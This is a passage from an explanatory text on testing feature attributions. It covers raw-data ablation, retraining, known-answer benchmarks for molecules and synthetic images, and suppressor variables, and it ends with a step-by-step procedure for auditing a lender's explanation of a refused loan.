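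## How to test a claim about the raw data

A lender tells an applicant that her debt payments were the main reason for refusing her loan. Anyone who has her record, the transformation T and the model g can check this by changing the debt payments in her record and running the whole pipeline again. The result shows how the pipeline depends on her raw data. Changing the transformed columns and running only g would show how the model uses its features. Both tests examine the software, so neither shows whether debt makes people default.

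### Changing the record and running the pipeline again

Ablation means replacing an input with a neutral value and measuring how much the output changes. The earlier applicant's debt of 20 and income of 40 gave a risk score of 50. Replacing only her debt with the baseline person's debt of 10 lowers the score by 25 points, and replacing only her income with the baseline income of 50 lowers it by 10.

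Her Shapley values were 22.5 for debt and 7.5 for income, which differ from the two drops because debt and income interact. But with only two variables, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the drops, which is 15 points here. An equal split of 15 points each would make that difference zero, so this test shows that the equal split is wrong.

There is no such exact check with 22 variables. Analysts instead replace the few highest-ranked raw variables together and compare the effect with that of replacing random sets of the same size. If replacing the top three moves the estimated risk by 8 points, that supports the ranking if random sets of three usually move it by 1 point, but not if they usually move it by 7. Like the tests of the rescale rule, this comparison checks the ranking more than the amounts, but it is still a far stricter test than checking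 the sign of the summed attributions.

The lowest-ranked features need testing too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports an experiment on house prices and wine quality in which 26 to 33 per cent of the lowest-ranked features changed predictions or explanations by more than the set tolerance. The ranking may still have been correct, since the lowest-ranked of several important features is still important, and a feature that rarely matters can matter in a particular case. But a lender shouldn't tell an applicant that a variable played no part in a decision just because it ranked last.

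Ablation has to start from the raw record, because editing the features can give an answer with the wrong sign. *Do machines dream of atoms?* (Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen, 2023) reports an example from a neural network that predicts logP, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water. The network receives a description of each atom and a list of the bonds. Deleting a chlorine atom from the input for one molecule raised the predicted logP by 0.53. Replacing the chlorine with hydrogen in the molecule itself and recomputing all the descriptions lowered it by 0.68, close to the true change of −0.65.

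Deleting the chlorine left information about it in the data, because the neighbouring carbon atom's recorded number of neighbours still included it. A lender would make the same mistake by changing the debt column without recalculating the debt-to-income ratio.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A large drop can also occur because the altered record is impossible, such as one whose oldest account is younger than its newest. As with Shapley values, the analyst can address this by taking replacement values from similar people or by changing both account ages together, though changing them together tests only the pair and not each age separately.

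Another remedy is to remove and retrain, often abbreviated to ROAR. The analyst removes the highest-ranked variables from everyone's data, trains a new model on the rest and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained without those variables, their absence is no longer unusual.

But retraining produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant. Suppose the lender's file lists her debt payments twice, once from her application and once from a credit agency, and the original model uses only the first figure. A model retrained without that figure can use the second and be just as accurate. The first figure would then look unimportant, although it decided her case. Retraining measures how much of a variable's predictive information the other variables can't replace, which is a property of the data rather than of the original model.

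The analyst must also remove variables before the transformation. If the analyst removes debt but keeps income and the debt-to-income ratio, the new model can recover debt by multiplying them. The method does not test an explanation for one person, because the same variables must be removed from everyone's data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses ROAR in a benchmark for tabular data and accordingly applies it to a single global ranking.

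### Data with a known answer

Researchers can check attributions against a known answer by generating raw data from a formula, transforming the data, training a model on the result and comparing the attributions for the raw variables with the formula. Koenen and Wright did this for scaling and encoding. However, the trained model may not have learned the formula. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore distinguish the features responsible for the true outcome from those that influence the model's prediction.

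In *Explainability in machine learning*, Bank of England researchers Cickovic and Serafino simulated 50,000 cases with 50 variables and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, ranked the variables with four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. The rankings nearly matched the true weights when the variables were independent. When the variables were mildly correlated, typically around 0.2, the median rank agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8.

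Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model, but they compared the rankings with the formula behind the data, not with the models' behaviour. A random forest may rely on several correlated variables where the formula uses one, and a correct explanation of that forest would then differ from the formula. The results are a good reason not to read attributions as facts about the world, but don't show how often the methods misdescribed the models.

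An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the lender's records and transformation but replacing g with a simple rule, such as the earlier one that refuses anyone whose ratio exceeds 0.35. The software should then return 1 for this applicant's debt and 0 for her income. If it doesn't, its results for the real model may be wrong too.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built a benchmark that carries changes in raw data through a transformation. It starts with artificial pictures of birds made up of parts such as wings, tail and beak. The software reduces each picture to a silhouette, follows its outline and records the distance of every point from the centre. This gives a series of up to 1,251 numbers, from which a model identifies the type of bird. To measure how much the wings matter, the researchers remove them from the picture, compute the outline again and record

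importance of the wings = f(picture) − f(picture without wings)

The training data include birds with missing parts, so these inputs aren't unusual for the model. The model's F1 score is only 0.63 (1 is perfect), but this doesn't affect the known answer, which describes what the model does rather than what it should do. The benchmark also accounts for what the transformation loses. Removing a part that lies wholly inside the outline, such as an eye, doesn't change the series, so that part's importance is zero.

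The benchmark's known answer reflects only one possible definition of importance. Suppose the model recognises a bird if it has either the right wings or the right tail. If a bird has both, removing one doesn't change the output, so the benchmark would give each part zero, whereas Shapley values would give each ½. The version for tables has a similar limitation. It lowers one variable by a hundredth of its range and records the change in the output, which is essentially a slope. Koenen and Wright argue that slopes are the wrong standard for methods that divide up a whole prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested, but any low score may partly reflect this difference in definition.

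### Tracing molecular fingerprints back to atoms

Chemists can run known-answer tests on realistic data, because a standard formula for logP assigns a contribution to every atom. Crippen's formula is

logP = Σᵢ nᵢaᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of atoms of type i in the molecule and aᵢ is the contribution of one such atom. There are about 100 types, which depend on the element and its immediate neighbours.

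Many chemical models receive a fingerprint instead of a list of atoms. For each atom, the software finds the fragments around it, up to two bonds away, and assigns each fragment to one of 2,048 positions. A position contains 1 if the molecule has a fragment assigned to that position and 0 otherwise. Since a large collection of molecules contains far more than 2,048 different fragments, unrelated fragments often share a position. These bit collisions make the transformation many-to-one.

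Rasmussen and colleagues trained a random forest on the fingerprints of 150,000 molecules to predict the values from Crippen's formula. To find an atom's attribution, they deleted every bit whose fragment contained that atom and measured the change in the prediction. They compared the pattern of attributions with the true contributions in 5,000 other molecules, using a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means the patterns match exactly. For comparison, they scored a trivial explanation that gives every atom an equal share.

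| Known answer | Average score of the attributions | Average score of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Crippen's contribution for each atom | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Total contribution of the fragments containing each atom | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The second row accounts for how the method works. Deleting an atom's bits removes a large piece of the molecule, but the method assigns the whole change to that one atom. When Rasmussen and colleagues adjusted the known answer in the same way, the score for one molecule rose from 0.66 to 0.99. The average score also rose, but the trivial explanation, which gives every atom an equal share, gained more, so the method's lead over it shrank from 0.22 to 0.14. The adjusted answer also no longer measures what each atom contributes, which is what a chemist wants to know.

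*MolExplain* (2026), which presents a tool for chemists, gives an example of this problem. A methyl group appeared to make a molecule less able to pass through membranes, probably only because it shared fragments with a neighbouring NH group. The tool displays smooth regions instead of a value for each atom. This discourages readers from attributing the effect to a single atom, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two groups.

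Bit collisions add a different error. In the data of Rasmussen and colleagues, one position stood for a rare fragment in 24 cases and for a much more common one in 6,050. The forest could learn almost nothing about the rare fragment from that position. If a molecule contains the rare fragment, the position's attribution mostly reflects the effect of the common one, which the molecule may not contain.

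Accurate predictions did not guarantee correct attributions either. For one molecule the forest predicted a logP of 1.06, and the true value was 1.07, but the attributions scored −0.33 even against the adjusted answer. The forest had learned that a certain ring lowers logP when three other fragments are present, although in Crippen's formula the contributions add up. The attribution to the ring therefore described the forest correctly but not logP. The neural network from the chlorine example predicted logP much better than the forest, with a typical error of 0.16 instead of 0.75, yet its attributions scored only 0.47 against Crippen's contributions.

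Editing the raw molecule is better only if the replacement is realistic, as hydrogen was for chlorine. Rasmussen and colleagues also replaced each atom with a dummy atom and recomputed the fingerprint. The results matched the adjusted answer less closely than equal shares did, probably because the dummy atom creates new fragments.

Some of an attribution method's success may come from the structure of the data instead of anything the model has learned. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) controls for this by using molecules that bind to a target according to a known rule and comparing each model's attribution score with the score of the same model trained on random labels.

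Outside such benchmarks, researchers can compare explanations with laboratory measurements. In *When machine learning models learn chemistry II*, Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly molecules inhibit Factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. They took pairs of molecules that differ in one part and compared the difference in total attribution with the differences in predicted and measured activity. For three attribution methods, the attribution differences correlated closely with the predicted differences, with an r² (squared correlation) of 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation with the measured differences was just as close for the training molecules, but for test molecules r² was only 0.07 to 0.09.

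The explanations therefore described the model well but would have been a poor guide to designing new drugs. The model was reasonably accurate on test molecules, with an r² of 0.63, so its overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem. For Crippen's logP, a much simpler property, the corresponding r² was nearly the same for training and test molecules (0.66 and 0.64).

### Suppressor variables

A variable can improve a prediction without carrying any information about the outcome by itself. Let s be a signal and n be independent noise, and suppose that one sensor records both and another records only the noise:

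x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s perfectly. Its weight of −1 on x₂ is correct, since raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But x₂ is unrelated to s. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of two channels of a brain recording that both pick up the patient's heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who took large weights as a sign of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

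Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the model's output is present in each variable:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here W contains the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the variables and Σ_ŝ is that of the model's outputs. If s and n both have a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives

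[[2, 1], [1, 1]] · (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so dividing by that variance changes nothing. The pattern correctly shows that the signal is present in x₁ and absent from x₂.

The pattern doesn't explain the prediction, because it gives x₂ a zero even though changing x₂ changes the output. It also describes whatever the model extracts, whether or not that is the right thing to extract. If the model output x₂, the pattern would be (1, 1), because both sensors contain the noise, so x₁ would get a 1 even though the model ignores it. The pattern also shows only that variables are associated, which doesn't establish that one causes another.

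For a pipeline with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each raw variable and the output, so an auditor can calculate it from raw records and predictions without seeing the model's weights. If the pipeline isn't linear, a covariance of zero doesn't rule out a relationship. For example, a risk that is high for both the young and the old may have zero covariance with age.

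Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients. If both sensors read 2 and the baseline is 0, the output is 0, but the marginal Shapley values are +2 and −2. Conditional filling only reduces them to +½ and −½ if the signal and noise are normally distributed. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that the methods that assign suppressors zero importance all use the correlations in the training data.

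Ablation doesn't expose a suppressor either. With both sensors, the model accounts for all the variation in the signal (R² = 1). Setting x₂ to its average of 0 leaves s + n, and R² falls to 0. Retraining on x₁ alone raises R² only to 0.5. Both tests therefore correctly rank x₂ as important to the model.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods that credit suppressors can't reliably support scientific discovery, the choice of treatments or even the diagnosis of faulty models. This is convincing for discovery and treatment. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model adjusts for age, but a researcher who saw age in the explanation might wrongly look for an effect of ageing on the disease. But age is a correct answer if a patient asks which entries in the record changed the prediction.

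The problem also affects audits for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using a difference between men and women, or it may be removing a sex-related distortion from another variable. An attribution can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor also needs to know how sex relates to the other variables and to job performance.

### A procedure for an auditor

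An auditor who wants to check a lender's claim about debt or income can proceed as follows:

1. **Obtain T and the raw data.** This includes the bin edges, loadings and lookup tables in use on the day of the decision, as well as the model and the baseline records. Run the applicant's raw record through the pipeline and confirm that it reproduces the original prediction. If it doesn't, any explanation may describe a different system.

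2. **Explain the whole pipeline in raw variables.** Repeat the calculation with different random seeds and baseline samples, and record how much the attributions vary. Patel recommends this for any claim that a processing choice changes an explanation, since it costs only a few extra runs.

3. **Vary reasonable encodings while keeping the model fixed.** For example, replace exact ages with the midpoints of five-year bins, then with the medians, and record both the attributions and the predictions. Small choices can matter. With five equal-width bins, Patel found that using medians instead of midpoints increased the typical change in age's share of the total attribution from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points. Use the same random seed for both encodings, and compare the change with the variation from step 2. A smaller change may still be real, but a reader comparing two separate runs couldn't detect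 it. The encoding that the lender actually used remains the right one for explaining the decision, and the others show how much the result depends on it.

4. **Ablate raw variables.** Replace the highest-ranked ones with values from similar real applicants, rerun T and g, and compare the change in the prediction with the changes from random and from low-ranked sets of the same size. Check the altered records for impossible combinations. If debt ranks first but replacing it moves the prediction no more than replacing a random variable does, the lender should not give debt as the main reason.
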